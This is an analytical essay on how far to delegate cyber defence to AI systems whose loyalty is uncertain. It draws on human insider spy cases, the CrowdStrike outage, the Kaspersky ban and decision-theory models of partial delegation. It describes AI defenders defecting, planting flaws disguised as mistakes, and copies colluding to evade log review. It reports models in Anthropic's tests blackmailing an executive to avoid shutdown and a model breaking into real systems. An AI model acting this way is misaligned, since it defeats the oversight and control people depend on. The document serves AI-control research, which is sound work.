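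A rough measure of the harm is the number of servers an attacker can reach multiplied by the number of days he goes undetected. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers. A typical outside attacker gets into 5 of them and the company throws him out after 2 days, so he does 10 server-days of harm. A disloyal administrator who can reach all 1,000 servers and stays hidden for 100 days does 100,000 server-days of harm, as much as 10,000 outside break-ins.

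If outsiders break in 100 times a year, they do 1,000 server-days of harm. An administrator with a 1% chance of being disloyal in any year does the same expected harm. The worked case puts the chance of misalignment in quiet times at 5%, and at that rate the administrator's expected harm is five times that of all the outsiders together.

The effects of precautions also multiply. If the administrator could reach only 100 servers and the company would catch him within 10 days, he could do a hundredth of the harm.

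This measure counts every day of access equally. That works for an intruder who reads a company's email for months, but much less well for one who steals a list of names, because the thief does most of the harm on the first day.

### Spies who were paid to catch spies

The American spies Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen are especially relevant because they were defenders who defected. Both worked in counterintelligence, which protects an agency against foreign spies.

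In 1983 the CIA put Aldrich Ames in charge of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations, which gave him access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. He began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that he identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources at a single meeting in June 1985. He had carried documents for the meeting out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that nobody checked packages any more.

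Ames used his access to expose these people, partly, he admitted, because they were the ones best placed to tell the CIA about him. Time's *Victims of Aldrich Ames* puts the total loss at three dozen agents, ten of whom the Soviets executed.

Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found that he had betrayed dozens of sources, at least three of whom were executed. Ames had already named two of those three, both KGB officers, so the two spies' death tolls overlap.

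Hanssen often searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to find out whether anyone was investigating him. In 1999 he came across the investigation into a KGB spy who was in fact Hanssen, and saw that the investigators suspected a CIA officer. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only when somebody had made an allegation. FBI computer specialists once found a password-breaking program on his computer and reported it to the Bureau's security programs manager. Hanssen told the manager that he needed it to connect a colour printer, and suffered no consequences.

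The Inspector General concluded that Hanssen was no "master spy". He was a mediocre agent and often reckless, yet he did more damage than any other spy in the FBI's history. His case suggests that choosing a less capable AI defender won't necessarily limit the harm if it defects. A weaker model may be worse at breaking into a system, but a defender with the right permissions can do harm without breaking in.

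Both agencies were slow to suspect their own people. When the CIA's sources began to disappear in 1985, it could blame some of the losses on Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who had also gone over to the KGB, but he could not have known about many of the others. The CIA then looked for a leak in its communications, and a senior official decided that problems specific to each case could explain its loss. The FBI focused on the CIA despite information that the spy might be an FBI employee.

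A disloyal AI defender would have even better cover during a rogue AI's attack, because people would expect damage and naturally blame the rogue AI for it.

The two cases also show that what an insider can access can matter more than how long he goes undetected. Ames gave up the ten sources within two months of first contacting the KGB. Hanssen betrayed some of his most important secrets in the first two months of his busiest period of spying. Catching either man after a year would have prevented much of the later harm, but it would have been too late for many of the people they named. An AI could copy far more than a few bags of paper in minutes.

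These are among the worst cases on record, so they indicate how much harm an insider can do rather than how much the average insider does.

### How few insiders it takes

In 2012 a NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan was training Afghan soldiers and police to take over the fighting, and some of them attacked coalition troops. Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012) lists 44 such attacks that year, which killed 61 people and made up 15% of coalition deaths. The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghan violence falls, but insider attacks up in 2012* (2012) gives similar figures from the Associated Press, with 45 attacks accounting for 61 of the 394 foreign troops killed.

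The Afghan forces had 333,000 members by the end of the year, or about 7,400 for every attack. Even if three people had taken part in each attack, more than 99.9% of the force would have taken part in none. The true number of attacks was probably higher, because the coalition generally did not report those that caused no casualties, but the attackers were still a tiny minority.

An average attack killed one or two people, and the attackers rarely stayed hidden once they had opened fire. But they started out armed and next to their targets, in places where soldiers had reason to feel safe.

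Commanders could not agree on why the attacks happened. NATO at first attributed about 90% of them to personal grievances and cultural differences. In May 2012 the coalition's commander, General John Allen, said that Taliban infiltrators had carried out about half, and in August he attributed about a quarter to infiltration or coercion by the Taliban. An infiltrator resembles an AI defender with a hidden goal, while a soldier who shoots after a quarrel is more like one that defects in response to a bad situation. If investigators struggled to tell these two cases apart in people, they may find it no easier with AI systems.

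The coalition kept working with the Afghan forces, which had taken charge of 80% of security missions by then. It ordered units to appoint "guardian angels", soldiers who protected colleagues working with Afghans, and introduced an eight-step vetting process for recruits. Attacks fell to 13 in 2013. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report confirms high toll from Afghan insider attacks in 2012* (2013) credits better vetting, more controlled training and fewer American soldiers. The troop reduction probably explains much of the fall, because insiders still caused 9.9% of coalition deaths that year.

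*Afghanistan* (2012), from the Washington research institute CSIS, objected that press coverage of the attacks was often misleading and that the numbers involved were still very limited. That is fair as a comment on the deaths, but the attacks also caused mistrust. The Taliban routinely claimed responsibility for them and boasted of having divided their enemies. A rogue AI could similarly claim to have corrupted AI defenders, and people who believed it might switch off loyal ones.

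### Harm without disloyalty

A defender with deep access can also do enormous harm by mistake. CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the update crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services.

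According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the program that checks updates let a faulty file through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so the update disabled about 109,000 machines a minute on average. Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help.

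CrowdStrike normally released new software versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was a different type of update, which the company used to respond quickly to new threats. These updates did not go through the same stages. Afterwards CrowdStrike promised to release them gradually too, starting with a small group of machines, and to give customers more control over when they received them.

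People fighting a rogue AI would have the same reason to skip such checks, but it would be stronger, because every hour they spent testing a defensive measure on a few machines would leave the rest exposed.

The CrowdStrike failure was also very easy to notice, since the affected computers showed a blue screen. A disloyal product with the same access could have waited until the worst moment to do visible damage, and then interfered with repairs. Deliberate defection could therefore do more harm than this failure, which affected 8.5 million machines.

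### A useful defender with doubtful loyalty

One day after the CrowdStrike failure, a US ban on new sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software took effect. Kaspersky is a Russian company, and hundreds of millions of people use its software. The US government had to decide whether to keep letting Americans rely on a useful defender that it did not trust.

The *Final Determination* by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave three main reasons for banning Kaspersky's software. Kaspersky must comply with requests from the Russian government. Its software can collect sensitive data about Americans. The software also runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where its full access to the computer would let the company install malicious programs or withhold protection.

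The Bureau considered whether Russia could use the product to harm the United States, and deliberately did not consider how well the software caught viruses. It pointed out that software can protect each customer without making the country safer overall.

Kaspersky (2024) replied that the ban was based on the political climate and "theoretical concerns" instead of a full evaluation of its products. It had offered to let a trusted third party verify them. It also said the ban would mainly benefit criminals by forcing customers to give up what it called the industry's best protection.

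The Bureau had found the company's proposals inadequate. Kaspersky's managers could change its internal data policies whenever they liked, and its engineers could get around them. Checks for malicious code would also miss part of the danger, because Kaspersky could do harm without inserting any. It could delay an update to chosen customers, or tell Russian hackers which weaknesses each computer had. This is equivalent to an AI defender standing aside, which is hard to detect because it leaves so little evidence.

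Kaspersky was right that the Bureau of Industry and Security's argument was largely about what the company could do, although *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) also announced trade restrictions on three Kaspersky companies for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. In its defence, the company cited 26 years of good service. That record could not show whether it would obey a hostile order, because until such an order came, a supplier that would obey would look just like one that would refuse.

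The ban was reasonable mainly because Americans could buy other antivirus software. In the expected-value model, the doubtful defender added little to the chance of survival, so even modest suspicion was enough to reject it. The case supports rejecting a doubtful defender when a more trustworthy one is nearly as good. But people facing a rogue AI might have no such substitute, and the case is a poor guide if rejecting the defender would mean losing.

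The government's Kaspersky ban exempted the company's threat reports, security training and advice, as long as they were purely informational. Americans could still learn from the company's experts without giving its software control of their computers.

### AI systems as insiders

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would act like disloyal employees, behavior it called agentic misalignment. In the best-known scenario, a model that handled a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the main findings. Models from every major developer tested would do at least some of the harm associated with disloyal insiders, including blackmail and corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to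 someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of this test, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, according to an Anthropic post republished by XSkill. Anthropic found that training a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas could, by itself, reduce the rate of agentic misalignment to zero. This is encouraging because those conversations were quite unlike the test, in which the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on it.

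Anthropic also warns that training a model directly on situations like those in the test may suppress the bad behaviour there without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere, so a defender that has stopped blackmailing executives may still be dangerous in other ways. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company still regards agentic misalignment as an active problem. It has good reason to, since Mythos 5, a later model than Haiku 4.5, broke into the systems of real organisations.

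*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned agent to an employee who sincerely believes in a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Such an employee does good work, passes every security check and is not knowingly hiding anything. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. But this follows from its definition, which covers only agents that behave well in tests, so the conclusion is not evidence of how common they are.

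AI systems used in security already have very different levels of access. Hugging Face's models read alerts and logs, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to repair their software, and OpenAI wants automatic systems to shut down dangerous activity in severe cases. A disloyal model may escape detection longest when it writes repairs, because a flaw it plants can look like an honest mistake and go unnoticed for years.

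Conventional security software like CrowdStrike's still tends to have the deepest access. In 2024 that software already contained machine-learning models, but they were designed to recognise attacks, not to make plans. If a company gives an AI agent control of such software, the agent gains the software's access to every machine that runs it.

AI insiders should be easier to watch than human ones in one respect, because a company can record every command an agent gives. Hanssen's case shows that records are useless if nobody reads them. If another copy of the same model reads them, it may be no more likely to report wrongdoing than Hanssen was to report his own.

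### One model in thousands of organisations

A successful security product runs inside thousands of organisations at once, which no human spy has done. The Bureau of Industry and Security said Kaspersky had 270,000 corporate clients. A popular AI defender could have as many, and every copy of it might share the same misalignment.

Suppose 5,000 organisations each use an AI defender with a 2% chance of being misaligned. The expected number with a misaligned defender is 100, whether they use the same model or different ones. If they all use different models that fail independently, the actual number will be close to 100 and almost certainly no more than 200. If they all use the same model, there is a 98% chance that the number is zero and a 2% chance that it is 5,000.

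Whether it is safer for organisations to share one defender model or use a variety depends on how many betrayals society can survive. A country could probably cope if defenders betrayed 100 ordinary companies, but perhaps not if they betrayed 5,000, so ordinary companies should use a variety of models. A shared model is safer if one betrayal anywhere would be a catastrophe, for example because every organisation stores a deadly virus. With 5,000 independent defenders, at least one betrayal is almost certain, while a single shared model keeps the risk at 2%. These organisations would do better to share the most thoroughly examined defender.

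A widespread failure is also harder to repair. CrowdStrike's failed update left more than 99% of Windows machines and all Mac and Linux computers unaffected, so people had plenty of working equipment for organising repairs. If one defender guarded nearly everything and turned on its users, they might have little working equipment left for the recovery.

Using one model everywhere may make defection more likely. A single disloyal copy in a hospital has little to gain by acting alone, since people would catch it and replace the others, but thousands of copies acting at once would have a much better chance of taking control. So d, the chance that misaligned defenders cause a catastrophe in quiet times, might be close to zero for a model that guards one company and much higher for one that guards banks, hospitals and power stations together. If d were 60% instead of the 20% in the worked case,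 the chance of attack at which delegation becomes worthwhile would rise from 3% to about 9%.

A widely used defender can learn from an attack on one customer and protect the rest within minutes. But the same knowledge would be valuable to it if it defected. The Bureau observed that Kaspersky's scanning put it in an excellent position to find new flaws in other companies' software, and gave it a list of the devices that had them.

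Customers may not know that they all depend on one supplier. Other companies had built Kaspersky's software into products they sold under their own names, which was one of the Bureau's reasons for the ban. Security products from a dozen companies could similarly all run on the same AI model.

Buyers have little reason to solve this problem themselves. In the example of the 5,000 organisations, each has a 2% chance of getting a misaligned defender whether or not the others use the same model, so the best product for each may be the one everyone else has already bought.

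## When is partial delegation better than full delegation or none?

The expected-value calculation compared putting AI defenders in charge of everything with not using them at all, but people can also delegate only part of the defence. Partial delegation works best when the first tasks delegated bring most of the benefit and the last ones bring most of the danger. If most of the danger comes with the first task, delegating a little can be worse than delegating everything or nothing.

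### How gain and loss grow

Let x be the share of the defence that people delegate, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose that full delegation would raise the chance of survival by 0.04 if the defenders were loyal, as in the worked case, and that the risk of disloyalty reduces this gain by 0.03. Full delegation then raises the chance of survival by 0.01, or 10 fewer catastrophes in 1,000 possible futures. The value of partial delegation depends on how the gain and the loss grow as x rises from 0 to 1.

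If the gain and loss from delegation both grow in proportion to x, the amount delegated, the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. With a gain of 0.04x and a loss of 0.03x, the net value is 0.01x. Each extra task adds as much value as the one before, so people with good reason to delegate the first should delegate them all. If the loss were 0.05x, every task would do more harm than good, and they should delegate none.

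Now suppose the gain is 0.04√x, which rises quickly and then more slowly, and the loss is 0.03x², which rises slowly and then more quickly. People should keep delegating until one more task adds as much loss as gain. That happens when 0.02/√x = 0.06x, so x is about 0.48. Delegating 48% of the defence gives a net gain of 0.021, about twice as much as delegating all of it.

The loss can also grow fastest when little is delegated. Suppose that delegating a share x of the defence brings a gain of 0.04x and a loss of 0.03√x. The worst choice is then to delegate about 14%, and people have to delegate more than 56% before they are better off than with no AI defenders.

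| Share delegated | Gain and loss in proportion | Gain levels off, loss speeds up | Gain in proportion, loss comes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14% | 1 | 14 | −6 |
| 48% | 5 | 21 | −2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

*Catastrophes prevented in 1,000 futures. A negative number means extra catastrophes.*

When AI defends a single large network, the benefit of delegating more often levels off, while the harm it could do by defecting grows faster and faster. AI can take over the most useful and tedious jobs first, such as sorting alerts, and each later job adds less. If delegating a share x means giving the defender that share of the servers for that share of the time, the harm it could do grows with x², because its reach and its time both grow with x. If the defender controls only half the network, people can also use the other half to recover.

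Delegating even a small part of defence, such as installing security patches, can bring much of the danger of full delegation if the job requires sweeping permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes an AI agent that installs patches and can write to any part of the organisation's file system. So when a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the evidence.

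Most of the benefit of delegation can come only when it is nearly complete. An attacker who can try every entrance may use one that the AI doesn't guard, so having the AI guard half of them may bring much less than half the benefit. This too favours full delegation or none over partial delegation.

Gain and loss are closest to proportional when the defence consists of many separate pieces, such as unconnected companies that each use an unrelated defender. If the companies are alike, the argument for protecting one with AI applies equally to the rest.

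Where the loss grows faster as more is delegated, partial delegation also protects people who have underestimated the danger. If the loss is really 0.06x², full delegation causes 20 extra catastrophes in 1,000 futures, while delegating 48% still prevents 14 catastrophes.

### Trusting an AI with some decisions but not others

Herrmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at which decisions people hand over. They consider three properties of an AI agent: accuracy (how good its beliefs are), alignment (how closely its goals match those of the person delegating), and reach (which problems and actions are open to it).

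Accuracy can make up for poor alignment, but only up to a point. In one example, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. On her own, she does best by opening it, which earns her 2 on average. Bob can decide for her after learning one of the amounts that is not in the box. If he shared her values, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob is equally likely to enjoy opening boxes more than Alice does or less, and because of this difference his choices would earn her only 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

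Herrmann and colleagues also ask when Alice should trust an agent with every problem she might face, rather than just one kind. They prove that she should do so only if she would agree with all of its preferences once she knew what it believed and wanted. If she and the agent would still rank even one pair of actions differently, she could face a problem in which only those two actions matter, and she would regret delegating it.

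A defender might share people's preferences about everything except whether to hand back control after a victory. It would not qualify for full delegation, but people could still safely let it search code for flaws, where that choice never comes up. Full delegation sets an especially high standard in a war because the enemy influences which problems the defender faces. A rogue AI that discovered the one disagreement between people and their defenders would try to create a situation where it mattered.

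Trusting an agent with particular problems is much easier than trusting it with all of them. Herrmann and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her adviser is far too cautious, giving a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when it is impossible. At 55 cents she would not buy on her own, but the adviser buys exactly when it is going to rain, which earns her 22.5 cents on average. At 90 cents the adviser never buys, although she would want the ticket if she heard the 60% forecast. Delegating still loses her nothing, because she would not have bought the ticket without the forecast either.

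The adviser in this example has poor judgement rather than bad values, but the same reasoning applies to misaligned agents. People can delegate a decision to such an agent if its different goals rarely affect that decision, or if its skill is worth more than the harm those goals cause.

This is more complicated when agents differ in what they can do, because an agent that can do more will also face different problems. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can choose from only three boxes and he can choose from those three plus two other good ones. If each is equally likely to face any of the boxes open to them, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.90. Alice would therefore do better by delegating to Bob as long as his fee is below 1.23.

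Reach can also make things much worse, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Bob had a sixth box that he liked opening and that was worth −20 to Alice. His average would fall from 1.90 to −1.75, and she would do better without him. She would do better still by keeping Bob and locking the sixth box. This is partial delegation, and it works only if people know which box is dangerous and can keep it shut.

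### Limiting how many cases an AI can influence

People may not know which decisions a misaligned AI would get wrong. Fudenberg and Liang study a hospital that doesn't know whether its AI is aligned or wants to do harm. The hospital chooses what patient information to give the AI, and the AI reports how that information relates to the need for treatment. The hospital gains a point for each patient it treats correctly, loses a point for each one it treats wrongly, and scores nothing for each one it leaves untreated.

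Suppose the hospital knows that 25 of every 100 patients need treatment. It gives the AI a single attribute, which only 1 patient in 100 has. A misaligned AI can falsely report that this patient needs treatment. But it can't get the hospital to treat the other 99, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, and the hospital knows that is false. The hospital can therefore gain or lose at most 1 point per 100 patients by using the AI.

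An attribute that 25 patients in 100 have would let an aligned AI identify everyone who needs treatment, for a gain of 25 points. A misaligned AI could use the same attribute to have the hospital treat 25 people unnecessarily, for a loss of 25 points. Fudenberg and Liang call this maximum reliance on the AI the trust point. At the distrust point, the AI gets no useful information and the hospital follows its own judgement. Any attribute between these extremes has a possible gain equal to its possible loss, so the two grow in proportion. The hospital should therefore trust the AI fully if it is more likely to be aligned than misaligned, and otherwise ignore it. Partial delegation is useful mainly to a hospital that refuses to risk more than a certain number of wrong treatments.

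The answer changes if 40 patients in 100 need treatment. An attribute that 40 patients have could still identify everyone who needs treatment. But a misaligned AI can report that none of those 40 need treatment and that two-thirds of the other 60 do. This matches the total the hospital knows, so the hospital treats the 60, none of whom need it, and loses 60 points. The extra information has helped the misaligned AI more than the aligned one.

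If slightly fewer than 20 patients have the attribute, this lie no longer works, because the AI would have to report that more than 40 patients need treatment. The most it can gain or lose the hospital is about 20 points. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point. The hospital's average score per 100 patients depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned:

| Chance that the AI is misaligned | Trust point | Hedge point | Distrust point |
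|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | −4 | 0 |

In this example, the hedge point is best when the chance of misalignment, q, is between one-third and one-half, which is the upper part of the 5% to 50% range for q. The thresholds would be different for a real defence.

When a hospital with several groups of patients becomes more suspicious, it should start hedging in the groups where it loses the least by doing so, rather than cut back everywhere at once. People could restrict AI defenders in the same way, beginning with the jobs that humans can do nearly as well.

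Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital choose how revealing the information could be. If 25 patients in 100 need treatment, a hospital that thinks the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned should choose information that can prove a patient needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't. The AI then selects about 13 patients. All of them need treatment if the AI is aligned, and 13% of them do if it is misaligned. The hospital gains about 2 points on average, whereas it would break even with fully revealing information or with none.

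This suggests looking for defensive jobs in which even the worst decision does some good. If engineers have a list of confirmed flaws and let an AI decide which ones they fix first, a disloyal AI can put the most dangerous flaws last, but every repair still helps.

The hospital has two advantages that people fighting a rogue AI may lack. It knows how many patients need treatment, so it can rule out some lies, whereas defenders may not know how many of their machines the attacker controls. The hospital's patients also all count equally, but some servers may matter much more than others. A rule that lets an AI disconnect only 1% of servers offers little protection if that 1% includes every backup.

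### Task, access, time and authority

Partial delegation can limit a defender's tasks, access, time, or authority to act. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several limits that can be combined. An agent may have only some of its principal's permissions, hold them only under certain conditions or until a set time, and pass them on only a fixed number of times. The last limit matters for AI defenders because one that can start a thousand helpers with its own permissions can get around any limit on how much a single agent can do. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose giving a helper only the permissions its part of the job requires.

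Limiting which tasks the AI does is the easiest kind of partial delegation to understand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) suggests many jobs that produce information without changing anything, such as finding forgotten machines on a network or working out how several minor flaws could combine into a serious attack. These jobs best suit an AI defender of doubtful loyalty when people can easily check the results, as they can with a list of flaws but not with a report that there are no intruders.

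Access limits determine what a defender could do if it ignored its task. They restrict a disloyal defender even if no one suspects it, unless it can break through them, as OpenAI's agents did. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the aim as giving an agent enough authority for its task and no more. This is difficult because an agent chooses its own route to a goal, and different routes need different permissions. An assistant writing a report might process confidential records on the company's machines, or it might disclose them by sending them to an outside service.

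People can often split what looks like a single permission into several. A defender that has to read every log, for example, doesn't also need to be able to delete logs or send them elsewhere. This matters most when a defender is chasing an intruder, because nobody knows in advance where the intruder will go, and people will be tempted to give the defender access to everything. Zhou and Zhang recommend judging such arrangements by the unauthorised effects that are still possible as well as by how the agent behaves. That is sound advice for AI defenders, because their good behaviour is only weak evidence of loyalty.

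Limiting when defenders run helps most if it keeps them off during the period when they are most dangerous. In the worked case, 9 of the 28 catastrophes under full delegation happen when there is no attack. People could avoid those 9 by switching the defenders on only once an attack begins. The defenders would start late, but the limit would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of surviving an attack with loyal defenders, which is 90% without the delay, did not fall below 80%.

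The timing should be reversed for defenders that are likely to defect during an attack. The treacherous defenders in the second case make an attack harder to survive, but people might use them in quiet times to strengthen the network and then remove them. With the quiet-time risks of the worked case, this would be worthwhile if the defenders' work raised people's chance of surviving an attack without them from 50% to more than 59%. People would also have to check the work for sabotage and notice the attack in time to switch the defenders off.

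Limits on authority let a defender see and plan a great deal but restrict what it can do without permission. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance. Within those bounds, AI could respond to several incidents at machine speed while people made the most consequential decisions. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want stricter control over irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than over reversible ones, such as flagging an entry in it.

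Letting AI defenders take only reversible actions on their own is probably the best way to get speed without full delegation, since disconnecting a suspicious laptop for an hour does little harm if the AI is wrong. But a series of reversible actions can have an irreversible result. Disconnecting every computer in a hospital for an hour could kill patients, so the limit has to cover the combined effect of the actions as well as each one.

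Keeping the final decision may also protect people less than they expect. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A defender that only gives advice may effectively make most of the decisions, despite its seemingly tiny share of the defence, if it chooses which options the people in charge see and they have no other way to understand the attack. The x in the curvature examples should therefore measure how much a defender can cause, including through the people it advises.

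Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses of AI agents and to expand their autonomy and permissions only as assurance improves. This is good advice where the loss starts slowly. Where the loss comes early, starting small puts people at the worst point on the curve. Before delegating any of the job, they need to redesign it to require less access. Gradual expansion also assumes that a defender's behaviour with little power predicts its behaviour with a lot, which isn't true of one waiting for an opportunity to defect.

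### Would the limits leave the defender too weak?

An AI defender restrained tightly enough to be safe may lose, and Vermeer suspected this about AI designed to hunt down a rogue system. Whether this is a good reason to remove the limits depends on how well people could do without AI defenders.

Consider the treacherous defenders again, which defect in 54% of attacks and, with full powers, leave people no chance when they do. Suppose that limits halve the capability gain, but people whose defenders defect keep four-fifths of the chance they would have had alone. Once an attack has begun, the chances of survival are:

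| | No AI defenders | Limited defenders | Full powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone survive 50% of attacks | 50% | 54% | 41% |
| People alone survive 10% of attacks | 10% | 27% | 41% |

In the first row, defenders would do more harm than good with full powers, but limits make them worth having. In the second, people have so little to lose from defection that they should accept the risk and give the defenders full powers. The objection is therefore right about the most powerful attackers. It is weaker for attackers that people have a fair chance of beating alone, and these may be more likely for some time.

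The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners told organisations in May to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That is reasonable for a company automating its paperwork, but it would rule out much of the work of fighting a rogue AI, so the advice doesn't settle how much to delegate to AI in an emergency.

### Would people drop the limits in a crisis?

Limits that slow a defender down are hardest to keep when people are losing. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, went out through a fast channel with fewer checks. Limits can also weaken without anyone deciding to drop them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval may start approving them without much thought. An attack would produce many such requests.

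People should therefore consider the chance that they will drop the limits when they decide whether to delegate at all. In the example with a loss of 0.06x², delegating 48% of the defence prevents 14 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, while full delegation causes 20. If there is more than a 41% chance that partial delegation will turn into full delegation, having no AI defenders is better. The threshold may be lower, because people are most likely to drop the limits during an attack, which is when a misaligned defender may be most likely to defect.

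Limits on an AI defender last longer when they take more work to remove. Staff can drop a rule against giving the defender a certain password in one phone call, but connecting it to an isolated backup system takes longer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished. The defender then loses its emergency powers unless somebody renews them, but the credentials may expire while it is still fighting a rogue AI. The agencies also want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

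People who discover that they have almost no chance against a rogue AI on their own may be right to drop a limit on an AI defender and accept a greater risk that it defects. But they should decide in advance what evidence would justify dropping the limit, and get that evidence from a source other than the defender that would gain the power.

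## How should one decide when nobody can estimate the probabilities?

The share of the defence that people should hand to AI depends heavily on q, the chance that the AI defenders are misaligned, and the evidence supports only a wide range for q. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing without a single agreed probability. In the example below, several of them favour partial delegation. The rule that sounds most cautious can favour either no delegation or full delegation, depending on which disaster people consider worst.

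### Why q and k are deeply uncertain

A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but does know the odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this measurable uncertainty "risk", to distinguish it from uncertainty that nobody can measure. Policy analysts now often speak of "deep uncertainty". According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

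This definition fits q, and it also fits k, the chance that misaligned defenders defect during an attack. The ranges of 5% to 50% for q and 30% to 80% for k are based on judgement, and informed people could defend either end of each.

More evidence of the same kind would not help much. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) use surveys to explain why. If a third of people don't answer a survey, sending it to ten times as many people at the same response rate still leaves a third of the answers missing.

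The same arithmetic applies to testing defenders. Suppose a defender behaves well in 99.9% of the kinds of situation that developers have tested, but a tenth of the situations it will meet are unlike any test. Its overall rate of good behaviour could be anywhere from 89.9% to 99.9%. A million more tests of the same kind would make the 99.9% figure more precise but would not narrow the ten-point range. Developers can narrow it only by testing new kinds of situation or by assuming that the untested ones are similar.

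### Three policies, two possibilities

The example uses the same inputs as the worked case: a 10% chance of attack, with people surviving 50% of attacks without AI defenders and 90% with loyal ones. Misaligned defenders defect in half of attacks and cause a catastrophe 20% of the time when no attack comes. For simplicity, q is the same whether or not an attack comes. The figures for partial delegation are assumptions, chosen to give it most of the benefit of full delegation and a small part of the danger.

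| Policy | Survival if defenders are aligned | Survival if they are misaligned | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 95% | 95% | 4 | 0 |
| Partial delegation | 98% | 92% | 1 | 3 |
| Full delegation | 99% | 76.5% | 0 | 18.5 |

*Regret is the number of percentage points by which a policy falls short of the best policy for that case.*

Someone who knew q could choose the option with the highest expected value. Full delegation gives a survival chance of 0.99 − 0.225q, partial delegation gives 0.98 − 0.06q, and no delegation gives 0.95 regardless of q. Full delegation is best if q is below about 6%, partial delegation if q is between about 6% and 50%, and no delegation if q is above 50%.

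Uncertainty about k matters much less here, because attacks are rare. If k were 30% instead of 50%, the 76.5% in the table would become 78.3%, and if k were 80%, it would become 73.8%. Once an attack had begun, k would matter as much as q.

Without a value for q, people can at least discard any policy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus on this among decision theorists and says the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. Here all three policies remain, because full delegation is best if the defenders are aligned, no delegation is best if they are misaligned, and partial delegation beats no delegation in the first case and full delegation in the second.

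### Planning for the worst

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule now called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in the table are 95%, 92% and 76.5%, so people who follow maximin choose no delegation. They get a guaranteed minimum without estimating q, which is appealing when a mistake could be fatal.

The trouble is that maximin leaves no room for evidence. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, imagines someone who worries that a ladder may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one is worth 1 unit if it is sound but causes an injury worth −10 if it isn't. Under maximin the owner throws the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound, as long as a defect remains possible. In the same way, people who apply maximin to the table refuse to delegate even if the chance of misalignment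 is one in a million. The economist John Harsanyi likewise argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*

People also have to decide what the worst case is. Dominitz and Manski point out that the chosen action can change markedly with the set of possibilities people consider. In the table, the chance of attack is known and the defenders' alignment is unknown. Suppose instead that people are willing to set q at 20% but have no idea whether an attack will come.

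The worst case for every policy is now an attack. People acting alone survive it 50% of the time. With full delegation, they survive 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 81% of the time. With partial delegation, they survive at most 80% of the time, because the table's 98% implies that even loyal defenders with limited powers win only 80% of attacks. Maximin now favours full delegation, although the defenders and the attacker are the same as before.

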